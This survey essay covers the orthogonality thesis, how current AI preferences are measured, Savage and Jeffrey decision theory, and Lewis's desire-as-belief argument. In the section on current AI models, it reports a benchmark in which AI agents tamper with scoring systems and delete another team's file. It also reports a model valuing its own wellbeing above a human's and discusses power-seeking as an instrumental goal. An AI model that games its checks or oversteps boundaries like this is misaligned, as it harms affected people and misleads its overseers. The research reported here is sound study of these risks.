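Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on one understanding of intelligence but object to its use in a standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. They think the claim about superintelligence concerns *general* intelligence, which is human intelligence but more of it, and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may realise that the point is for them both to have fun, and let the child win. The thesis, in their view, concerns only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

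Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to realise that killing everyone would be bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first kind of realisation but not the second.

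Häggström replies that the program could consider all these thoughts, but would accept only those it found to be true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad if it doesn't change the number of wins, and the program would be right to reject the claim that it is. If "bad" means something else, such as breaking the Ten Commandments, the program could agree that killing everyone is bad and not care.

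That reply works for an agent with a clear final goal. Müller and Cannon are right that people often revise their aims without appealing to a deeper aim they could name. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what their final goals are, if they have any. Even if he is wrong, Müller and Cannon would still need a reason to think that every highly intelligent agent would reflect on its goals as people do, and that doing so would lead it to better ones.

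### Whether intelligence needs values to work

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no intelligence could cope with the real world if its values were separate from its knowledge. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. No agent could examine every possibility and pick the one with the highest utility, so it needs a way to ignore nearly all of them.

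An animal's values can guide it before it knows the facts. A bitter taste, for example, makes it spit out a berry that may or may not be poisonous. Heylighen thinks that knowledge and values evolved together and that perception itself picks out whatever matters for survival. He believes that language models, the systems behind chatbots, combine knowledge and values in a similar way. They produce text that plausibly continues what came before, and because people wrote the text they learned from, plausible continuations tend to be both sensible and ethical. A model asked to design a paperclip factory wouldn't suggest using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models and that an agent obsessed with one goal would be less intelligent.

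This directly challenges the strong form, since it implies that having only one simple goal would make an agent worse at thinking. Heylighen is surely right that a limited agent can't consider every possibility, but that doesn't mean it needs a rich set of human-like final goals to guide its attention. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 4 × 10^88 sequences, and they select moves that help them win. A paperclip-maker could likewise learn which things are usually worth noticing for making paperclips.

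Heylighen could answer that such shortcuts work in chess but fail in an open-ended world. That may be true, and it may explain why evolved creatures have so many desires. The weak form would be unaffected even if most intelligent agents had mixed values, as long as agents with other goals were possible.

### Whether goals converge as intelligence grows

The philosopher Nick Land inspired the more sweeping claim that goals converge as intelligence grows. Land argued that an intelligence devoted to improving itself would outcompete one with any other goal. On this view, advanced minds would come to want greater intelligence for its own sake, whatever their makers intended and whether or not there are moral truths.

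One reply is that agents with different final goals can share many instrumental goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists survival, resources and greater cognitive ability among things writers on AI think would serve almost any final goal. A paperclip-maker and a machine that wanted only to become more intelligent might therefore behave alike for a long time. They would differ once the paperclip-maker had to choose between more intelligence and more paperclips.

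Land's supporters could say that by then the self-improver would have won. Christiano similarly suggests that systems which simply want to reproduce and expand their influence may have a basic advantage. If so, competition would limit which agents were common, but it wouldn't show that the losing agents were impossible or that their goals had changed as they learned.

Other positions fall in between. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent revises it. The goal could settle at almost any point if the orthogonality thesis is true, but at only one if moral knowledge always brings right motivation. There might also be several such points, and where an agent ended up could depend on where it started. According to the obliqueness thesis, another intermediate view, greater intelligence changes values without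 making them all converge.

### What measurements of current AI models show

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues measured whether more capable language models have more similar preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Each model had to choose the outcome it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

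They then looked for utilities that would best predict the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which reflects how much the model's answers vary. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

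The models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had more similar utilities and more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models have similar preferences because they learned from much of the same text, so the similarity may not be evidence that goals converge with intelligence. Part of the trend could also come from how the preferences were measured. Less capable models answered less consistently, which can make two models look different even if their underlying preferences are the same. Making a model choose "A" or "B" may also produce an apparent preference where it has none. A better test would compare equally capable models that had learned from very different texts.

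The results don't suggest that capable models are discovering moral truths either. The preferences of GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

More recent tests show large differences in behavior among capable models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each model attempting each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100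 MB file that another team was using. The table combines results from Gray Swan, Faisal and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures count against the idea that any model able to do complex work will also do it honestly, and against Heylighen's suggestion that learning from human text is enough to keep a model's intermediate steps acceptable. But cheating rates don't measure final goals. An agent might delete a file because it doesn't care about the other team, or because it wrongly believes that nobody needs the file. The models may also differ in capability, so differences in their goals may not explain all of the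 variation in cheating rates.

Better measurements of this kind could show which goals AI developers tend to produce, and that matters a great deal in practice. But they couldn't settle the orthogonality thesis, which says that a highly intelligent agent could have more or less any goal. Even if every capable model had the same preferences, someone might still be able to build one with different preferences. And if preferences varied widely among existing models, that would show only that a few of the countless possible combinations of intelligence and goals can exist.

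## The view that the dividing line is partly a convention

Savage's theorem gives an agent a single set of credences only if each prize is worth the same to the agent in every state, and the agent's choices can't show whether that is true. Some economists and philosophers conclude that decision theorists draw the line between belief and desire partly by convention. On this view, the choices are facts about the agent, but how much we attribute to credence and how much to utility depends on how we decide to describe the agent. Baccelli (2019) notes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the economist Edi Karni calls the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state a convention that Savage's axioms don't imply.

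### Aumann's letter to Savage

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops Aumann's example. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find out from the bets her husband is willing to make.

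Suppose her death would make him more cautious about money. For him, a sum of *x* dollars has a utility of *x* if she lives and √*x* if she dies. He has a credence of 0.5 that she will die and 0.1 that she will be home within a week. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on her early return (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) than on her early return (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). Which bet he prefers depends on the size of the prize, which violates Savage's axiom P4, so an observer would at least notice that something was wrong.

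If Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much without her, his bets still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. He gives her an even chance of surviving the operation, but because a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies, he bets as though she were twice as likely to live as to die. Savage's method therefore assigns him a credence of 2/3 in her survival. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he would pay nothing for a bet that she will die, and would look certain that she will live. She might agree to the operation because of his apparent certainty.

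Savage answered that the example misdescribes the prizes. Mr Smith doesn't win "$50" but "$50 and my wife is alive" or "$50 and my wife is dead", and he can value these differently. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then need an act that gives Mr Smith "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. Redescribing the prizes also removes every case of state-dependent utility, although P3 and P4 are meant to be assumptions that an agent could violate. Savage admitted that the problem was serious, but told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

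### Trading credence against utility

The difficulty is quite general. Take any agent who maximizes expected utility, and replace the agent's credence in each state with any other credences above zero that add up to 1. Then adjust the utilities to compensate:

new utility in a state = old utility in that state × (old credence in the state ÷ new credence in the state)

Expected utility multiplies each utility by the credence in its state, so the new credence cancels out. Each state contributes what it did before, so every act keeps its old expected utility and the agent's choices stay the same.

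Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a man who is completely paralysed by an illness and might recover within a year. His wife can pay $10,000 for a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent to whether she buys it. The policy gains her $90,000 if he stays paralysed and costs her $10,000 if he recovers. If each dollar matters equally to her in both cases, her credence that he will stay paralysed must be 10 per cent, because 0.1 × $90,000 = 0.9 × $10,000.

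But she loves him, and may care more about money if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth half as much to her when he is paralysed, her credence in paralysis must be 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The expected gain and loss then balance again, since (2/11) × 90 × 0.5 = (9/11) × 10. Other assumptions about how much a dollar is worth to her give other credences.

| Worth of a dollar if he stays paralysed, relative to if he recovers | Her credence that he will stay paralysed |
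|---|---|
| the same | 10% |
| 1/2 | 18% |
| 1/9 | 50% |
| 1/81 | 90% |

Offering her more policies wouldn't help. If the payout were only $50,000, for example, she would turn the policy down on every row of the table.

*State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, argues that Savage's credences are unique only relative to a choice of which prizes count as constant, meaning worth the same in every state. There may be several reasonable choices, so looking for a constant prize may not avoid the problem. For example, suppose that a pound will be worth either one dollar or two dollars tomorrow, and that a trader is indifferent between winning $100 in the first case and winning $100 in the second. An observer who treats dollars as constant will give him a credence of 1/2 in each exchange rate. But the trader would rather win £100 in the second case, when it will buy twice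 as many dollars, so an observer who treats pounds as constant will give him a credence of 2/3 in the second rate. Both observers would predict all his bets correctly, in either currency.

Financial analysts use this freedom on purpose. When they price options, they often treat a dollar as worth the same in every state and adjust the probabilities to account for any difference. If a boom and a slump are equally likely but an extra dollar is worth twice as much in a slump, they calculate as though the slump had a probability of 2/3, but they don't treat this number as a forecast.

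Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some early theorists thought it hardly matters which description we use if they all predict the same choices. That is fair if we only want to know which policies the wife will buy. But people often want to know someone's credences for other reasons. An investor may ask what a property expert believes about house prices to decide what to buy herself, not to predict how the expert would bet. If a crash would ruin the expert or make him stop caring about money, his bets could mislead her badly.

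### Ranking propositions instead of bets

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a different version of decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out its foundations. Savage kept acts, states and consequences apart, but *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that all three are propositions in Jeffrey's theory. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would like them to be true. Credences and utilities both attach to propositions, and Jeffrey called the utilities "desirabilities".

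If A and B can't both be true, the desirability V of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their credences P:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of going for a swim with friends, which Savage had treated as a plain consequence. If a swim has a desirability of 10 without cramp and −10 with cramp, and the swimmer thinks cramp has a 10 per cent chance, then the swim has a desirability of 8. The value of a swim with cramp also depends on her credences, because she might or might not drown. Bolker's version of expected utility theory assumes that every proposition divides further in this way, so it contains no final outcomes that an agent could value without any beliefs about what they would lead to.

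Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it didn't require people to consider impossible gambles. Savage's theory may require an agent to imagine that fine weather tomorrow depends on the toss of a coin, whereas Jeffrey's lets her keep her actual beliefs about what causes what. But her preferences then provide less evidence about her, because they no longer include her ranking of those imaginary gambles.

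Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses the conditions under which numerical credences and desirabilities exist and how far preferences fix them. Broome explains that the desirabilities are unique only up to "fractional linear" transformations. For suitable numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, we can replace the original credences and desirabilities with

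new credence = P(cV + d)

new desirability = (aV + b) ÷ (cV + d)

Three conditions make the numbers suitable:

- *ad* − *bc* is greater than 0, which keeps the propositions in the same order.
- *cV* + *d* is greater than 0 for every proposition with a credence above 0, which keeps its new credence above 0.
- *cV* + *d* equals 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, which makes the new credences add up to 1.

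Jeffrey gave propositions that are certain a desirability of zero, so *d* has to be 1. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, compares this choice of zero to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose a woman has applied for a job. Her credence that she will get it is 0.4, and getting it has a desirability of 1. Her credence that she won't is 0.6, and not getting it has a desirability of −2/3. She will hear on Monday or Tuesday, and she thinks bad news tends to come early: her credence is 0.1 in an offer on Monday, 0.4 in a rejection on Monday, 0.3 in an offer on Tuesday and 0.2 in a rejection on Tuesday. She doesn't care which day she hears. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the transformation gives the following results.

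| Proposition | Old credence | Old desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the job | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| She hears on Tuesday | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| She gets the job or she doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She hears on Monday | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.42 | −0.40 |
| She doesn't get the job | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.40 | −1 |

The order of preference is the same in both descriptions, but in the first she expects a rejection, and in the second she expects an offer and minds rejection more. Switching between the descriptions multiplies the credences of two equally desirable propositions by the same amount, so her preferences still determine which of the two she thinks more likely. They leave open how likely she thinks good news is compared with bad news.

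A diagram helps show why this works. We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the same point, with its credence as the horizontal coordinate and its credence times its desirability as the vertical one. An offer is the arrow (0.4, 0.4) and a rejection is (0.6, −0.4). An arrow's slope is its proposition's desirability, so she prefers the arrow with the greater slope. To combine two incompatible propositions, we add their arrows. Here the sum is (1, 0), which is flat because "she gets the job or she doesn't" has a desirability of zero.

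The transformation in the table slides the tip of each arrow sideways by half its height. An offer moves to (0.6, 0.4) and a rejection to (0.4, −0.4). The arrows still add up correctly, and their order by steepness is unchanged. The same holds if we stretch, slant or rotate the whole diagram, as long as we don't flip it over and every arrow still points to the right. The preferences depend on how the arrows lie relative to one another, and the direction we label "credence" is partly our choice.

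How freely we can choose *c* depends on how good and how bad things can get. If nothing is better than getting the job or worse than being rejected, *c* can be anything between −1 and 1.5, and her credence in an offer could be any number between 0 and 1. If desirabilities had no upper bound, a negative *c* would make *cV* + *d* negative for some propositions, and if they had no lower bound, a positive *c* would do the same. If they had neither bound, *c* would have to be 0 and her credences would be unique. It isn't obvious that anyone has unbounded desirabilities, and the agents in Savage's theorem never do, because their utilities are bounded.

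Schwarz suggests separating an agent's values from her beliefs by looking only at complete possible worlds, which settle every question. A complete world can come about in only one way, so its desirability doesn't depend on her credences and can stay the same while she learns. This is a good reason to think values can be independent of learning in Jeffrey's theory, at least if the theory allows complete worlds, which Bolker's version doesn't. But the values still aren't identifiable, since if the job were the only thing at stake, the transformation would change the value of every world in which she gets it from 1 to 0.67.

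### What else credences do

A natural reply is that credences also change with evidence and can be accurate or inaccurate, besides guiding choices. If the wife in the insurance example has a credence of 10 per cent in her husband's paralysis, that ought to show in how she responds to new evidence.

Learning by itself does little to separate the two descriptions. Suppose she gets an encouraging medical report, and thinks such a report is half as likely if he will stay paralysed as if he will recover. Conditioning on the report halves her odds on paralysis. On the first description, a dollar matters equally to her whether or not he is paralysed, and her odds fall from 1:9 to 1:18. On the second, a dollar matters half as much to her if he is paralysed, and her odds fall from 2:9 to 1:9. On both, the most she would now pay for the same policy is about $5,260, so the descriptions are still equivalent.

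The two descriptions differ in how strongly she expected an encouraging report. If the chance of such a report is 80 per cent when her husband will recover and 40 per cent when he won't, her credence in getting one should have been 0.76 on the first description and about 0.73 on the second. An observer who knew that credence could tell which description was right. But the observer can't infer it from her bets on the report, because good news about her husband also makes money more valuable to her.

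Calibration is another role for credences outside choice. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60 per cent of the days for which she gives a 60 per cent chance of rain. Credences inferred by assuming that a dollar is worth the same whatever happens will be badly calibrated if it isn't. Calibration therefore shows why it matters which credences someone has, but it is evidence of what those credences are only if we already know that the person is well calibrated, and many people aren't.

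Knowledge of cause and effect is more useful. The woman deciding about her umbrella has a credence of 0.6 in rain and her first set of utilities (5, 0 and 10). If she hasn't decided yet and gives each act a credence of 0.5, Jeffrey's theory allows the transformation with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.55. After it, she still prefers to take the umbrella, but her credence in rain is 0.6 if she takes it and about 0.35 if she leaves it at home, as though leaving it were evidence of good weather.

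Hardly anyone believes that about umbrellas. If we assume that her choice tells her nothing about the weather, *c* must be 0 and her credence in rain is 0.6 after all. So one ordinary assumption about her beliefs can fix the rest of her credences, but that assumption doesn't come from her preferences. *A unified Bayesian decision theory* instead adds preferences to Jeffrey's theory, and proves that if the agent also ranks conditional prospects, such as "I stay dry, if it rains", then her credences are unique.

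### Using more evidence from choices

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed looking at agents who can influence which state comes about. Suppose that the wife can choose between two kinds of care for her husband, and that her credence in paralysis is 0.1 with one and 0.3 with the other. Any alternative description would multiply her credence in recovery by some number *x* and her credence in paralysis by some number *y*, and would have to use the same two numbers for both kinds of care. Since the credences must add up to 1 each time,

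0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 1

0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 1

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, so there is no alternative description. If there were only one kind of care, there would be one equation and infinitely many solutions.

According to Baccelli, this argument assumes that using her influence is no burden to the agent, or the same burden however she uses it, and that the value of money in a state doesn't depend on which act she chose. Influence can also make bets harder to interpret, because an archer who has bet that he will miss has a reason to miss on purpose. Many people whose opinions we want have no influence over the events in question. Mr Smith can't affect his wife's operation, and an economist's forecast doesn't bring about a recession.

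Baccelli shows that credences can sometimes be separated from state-dependent utilities even when an agent can't influence events, which Drèze and Aldo Rustichini had thought impossible. Some cautious people have a set of credences and judge each act by whichever credences in the set make it look worst. They in effect use different credences for different acts, so the same kind of argument can identify their beliefs even if they have no influence. The argument doesn't work for people who maximize expected utility and can't influence events. Decision theorists usually regard expected-utility maximizers as the most rational agents, yet their beliefs are the hardest to identify from their choices.

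Other economists change what the agent can win or what she knows. Karni's method is to offer larger and larger sums, so that any limited stake the agent has in the outcome matters less and less, but Tsakas points out that this requires either enormous payments or hypothetical ones. Jay Lu's method is to give people information and study how their choices vary with it. Tsakas thinks this is promising, though it may need a lot of data.

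Tsakas's own method needs only two answers from the wife. It introduces a *proxy*, a second question that she has no stake in once she knows how her husband is. Suppose he is in a trial of a new drug. She knows he had a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got.

1. The researcher offers her bets on whether he got the drug that count only if he recovers. In that case a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so the bets reveal her credence. It is 0.8.
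2. The researcher offers similar bets that count only if he stays paralysed. These reveal a credence of 0.4 that he got the drug.
3. Her overall credence that he got the drug is 0.5. If *r* is her credence in recovery during the trial, then 0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* is 0.25.
4. Her credence that he got the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives a credence of 0.1 that he recovers if he got the placebo.

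A placebo doesn't affect his chances, so 0.1 is also her credence that he would recover if there were no trial. But she was indifferent to the insurance policy, which suggested she was 90 per cent confident that he would recover. Both results can be right only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well. Tsakas invented the numbers to illustrate the method. If a real person gave answers that implied such a ratio, most researchers would suspect a problem with the trial before they accepted the result.

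The method replaces the plainly false assumption that she has no stake in her husband's health with assumptions that are easier to believe. Once she knows the result, she must not care which treatment he had, so the drug can't have side effects. She must believe that the placebo does nothing and that the 50 per cent figure is correct. Her choices could sometimes disprove these assumptions but never confirm them. She must also think that the drug affects his chances, which her choices can confirm if the first assumption holds. If no trial is available, the researcher can tell her that a doctor has predicted a recovery and that there is a 50 per cent chance the doctor is a charlatan.

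### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Baccelli argues that when an agent can't influence events, fully separating its beliefs from its values requires using preferences that no choice could reveal. In the version of Mr Smith's case where he would enjoy everything half as much without his wife, two descriptions of his beliefs and values predict the same bets, so more bets of the same kind can't decide between them.

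In a method due to Karni and David Schmeidler, Mr Smith ranks outcomes such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed". He also ranks lotteries between these outcomes. The chances in each lottery are stated, so his own credences play no part. From his answers, the researcher would learn that a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. The researcher can then allow for this when interpreting his real bets, and work out that he gives the operation an even chance of success.

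No one could offer Mr Smith those outcomes, because no one can let him choose whether the operation succeeded. Economists who want to study only what people choose may therefore object that his answers are only verbal reports. Baccelli points out that Savage's own assumption is open to the same objection. If $50 is worth the same to Mr Smith in both states, he is indifferent between "$50 and she has lived" and "$50 and she has died", and he can't choose between those either.

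Tsakas's method also relies on more than choices, because it assumes that the wife doesn't care which treatment her husband had, so it doesn't refute Baccelli. But it shows that the extra assumptions can be modest. If she has a real credence in his recovery, as Tsakas supposes, then the observer's description of her is partly a convention, but her belief is not. Someone who thinks that credences only summarise choices can't say this, and has to accept that 10 per cent and 18 per cent are equally correct.

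## The view that wanting is a kind of believing

In *Desire as Belief*, the philosopher David Lewis (1988) describes a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is affable, sensible and fair-minded, and is an old friend of one of the voters. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly chooses Meane because she believes that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis presents the case as a challenge to Humeans, since a belief about what is good seems to have moved her against her desires.

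Lewis, who was a Humean, answered that she has two desires. Her desire to have Neiss as a colleague is "warm", so the prospect of fulfilling it pleases her. Her desire to hire the best candidate is "cold", but cold desires can also move people to act. Anti-Humeans suspect that the cold desire is just her belief about what would be good. Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire", a word that J. E. J. Altham coined.

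If besires exist, a complete list of the voter's beliefs would include some of her desires. Two voters who agreed about everything, including what would be good, would also share any desires of this kind. But people who agreed about all the ordinary facts could still want different things if they disagreed about what is good.

### Gregory's defence

Some anti-Humeans think that only a few desires are besires. Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) defends the bolder view that all desires are. On this view, to desire something is to believe you have a normative reason to bring it about, meaning that something counts in favour of doing so (Gregory 2022). The reason needn't be moral. A woman who wants to read a novel may simply believe that it would be fun.

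A reviewer in *Mind* identifies two main arguments in the book. The first is that if a person's beliefs about her own reasons are desires, two claims usually thought to conflict can both be true: only desires motivate people, and those beliefs can motivate her. The second is about rationality. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, it makes sense for Vernon to buy one, even if both would enjoy it equally. It also makes sense to do what you believe you have a reason to do. Gregory thinks the best explanation of both facts is that wanting to do something is believing you have a reason to do it.

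An obvious objection is that we often believe we have a reason to do something without wanting to do it. Gregory imagines Sarah, who says she has good reasons to give to charity but doesn't want to. She may mean that she wants *not* to give, because she also sees reasons against it. She would then have two conflicting desires and a belief to match each. The reviewer offers a harder case, in which Kunal is exhausted and doesn't much want to help at a soup kitchen, but goes because he thinks he has most reason to. He doesn't deny having some desire to help, but he thinks his judgement is mainly what moves him.

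In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory discusses Sally, who knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking but keeps smoking. He thinks she does want to stop, which is why her failure frustrates her. Desires can motivate people, but they don't always, just as beer doesn't always make people drunk.

Desires without a matching belief are harder to explain. Hunger doesn't look like a belief about reasons, since we get hungry whatever we believe. Gregory separates the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast can have the feeling without the desire, and people who want dessert often have the desire without the feeling. A heroin addict may crave the drug even though she believes she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that a weak desire may be motivating her far more than it should, or that she is acting on a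 compulsion rather than a desire.

The reviewer's best counterexample is someone who has been working in the hot sun and sees a vat of paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie. He feels strongly inclined to drink it, though he knows it would taste awful and he has no reason to. Gregory points out in the book that some beliefs persist even when the person rejects them on reflection, as when someone sincerely says that women and men are intellectual equals but still acts as though they weren't. Even so, it is hard to accept that the worker believes he has a weighty reason to drink paint.

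Gregory could deny that this inclination is a desire and call it a misleading appearance, but that would defend the theory by narrowing it. If cravings, compulsions and the drives of simple animals aren't desires, then some states still motivate behavior without being beliefs. Much of the Humean's distinction between belief and desire would then remain, under different names.

Gregory has evidence that many desires respond to what we learn. A trailer made *The King's Speech* look dull to him, but good reviews and friends' recommendations made him want to see it. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence. A Humean could also say that Gregory already wanted to see good films and learned that this was one.

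### Lewis's argument

Lewis tested a more precise claim, that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He used Jeffrey's decision theory and put desirabilities on a scale from 0 to 1 so that they could equal credences. If V is desirability and C is credence, the claim is that for any proposition A,

V(A) = C(A is good)

In *Desire as belief II* (1996), Lewis gave a simple argument against it:

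1. If the equation holds for every rational agent, it still holds after an agent learns that A is true. Her new credence that A is good is the credence she used to give it on the supposition that A is true, written C(A is good | A). This must also be the new desirability of A.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Critics call this assumption "Invariance".
3. It follows that C(A is good | A) = C(A is good). In other words, A and "A is good" must be independent.
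4. Even if they start out independent, the agent can learn something else that makes them dependent. The equation then fails.

Lewis defended Invariance using Jeffrey's averaging rule. Learning A doesn't change the weights on the different ways A could come true. Lewis thought it doesn't change the value of each way either, provided each way is described fully enough that the description includes what is good.

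Suppose the voter missed the final meeting. Her credence is 0.5 that the department hired Meane and 0.5 that hiring Meane would be good, and she thinks the two are independent. A colleague then tells her that the department either hired Meane or turned down someone it would have been good to hire. This rules out one of the four possibilities, that the department turned Meane down and hiring Meane would not have been good.

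| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The department hired Meane, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The department hired Meane, and this isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It turned Meane down, and hiring Meane would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It turned Meane down, and hiring Meane wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that hiring Meane is or would have been good rises to 2/3, because this is true in two of the three remaining cases. But if she supposes that the department hired Meane, only two cases are left, and the hiring is good in one of them, so her credence on that supposition is still 1/2. The remark also gives her no reason to want Meane's appointment more, because it rules out none of the ways the department could have hired Meane. The equation fails because the desirability stays at 1/2 while her credence has risen to 2/3.

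The gap can be much larger. If both credences start at 0.1, the same remark raises her credence that hiring Meane would be good to about 0.53, while the desirability stays at 0.1. Hájek and Pettit conclude in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that saying desire only roughly matches belief wouldn't help.

### Ways around the argument

The colleague's remark mixes a fact about the hiring with a claim about value. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) prove that the equation can hold for factual propositions if the agent treats facts and values as independent and learns only pure facts. But people also hear mixed remarks like the colleague's, and facts often bear on values. If the department usually hires well, the news that it hired Meane is evidence that the choice was good. Bradley and List accept that facts can bear on values in this way, and think Invariance is implausible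 in such cases.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest switching to causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that versions of Lewis's argument return under some standard formulations of that theory. He prefers to question whether every proposition is one that an agent could coherently learn.

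Huw Price proposed a different equation:

V(A) = C(A is good | A)

This gives the right answer after the colleague's remark, since both sides are still 1/2. It is also plausible in its own right. If the voter trusts the department's judgement, she should consider, in deciding whether she wants it to hire Meane, that it would probably do so only for good reasons.

According to *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017), Lewis replied that Price's equation really means that an agent desires A to the extent that she expects something objectively good to happen if A is true. Rational people with the same credences would then all want the same things. Lewis thought this was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism, but he didn't try to refute it. Campbell adds that the standard of goodness could differ from person to person, so rational people could still have different desires.

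Campbell also argues that Lewis's argument is unsound. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. It is trivially good for H to be true and not good for it to be false, so Lewis's equation gives H a desirability of 1 and its denial a desirability of 0. Together with Jeffrey's averaging rule and Invariance, this implies that C(A is good) always equals C(H | A). Campbell concludes that Lewis was not entitled to treat "A is good" as an ordinary proposition that could be true or false independently of A.

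But no ordinary proposition could fill this role. The colleague's remark doesn't change the voter's credence in H on the supposition that the department hired Meane, but it raises her credence in any ordinary proposition substituted for "hiring Meane would be good". Lewis had already proved similar results about conditionals. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument against the equation, and that those results are controversial. But if the equation requires "A is good" to behave as no ordinary proposition can, that is a serious problem for it, even if a different argument is needed to show it.

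Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" vary with the agent's state of mind. If "hiring Meane would be good" means "I approve of hiring Meane", the sentence can express a different proposition when the voter's attitudes change. Lewis called this "too easy", because there is nearly always some proposition with the right credence. The proposal also makes disagreement puzzling, since one voter's approval is consistent with another's disapproval. Worse for the anti-Humean, a belief about what one approves of seems to report a desire, so it can hardly replace the desire.

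Hájek and Pettit's proposal works better for "right". Suppose the right act is the one that is expected to do the most good, given the agent's own credences. Two doctors with different test results could then use "right" differently and still have good reason to compare their evidence.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, argue directly against Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used, a proposition that is certain always has the same desirability, usually zero, so the desirability of A moves towards that level as the agent becomes surer of A. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day won't be very excited to learn that she will. Invariance is therefore false in Jeffrey's theory, at least on its standard interpretation.

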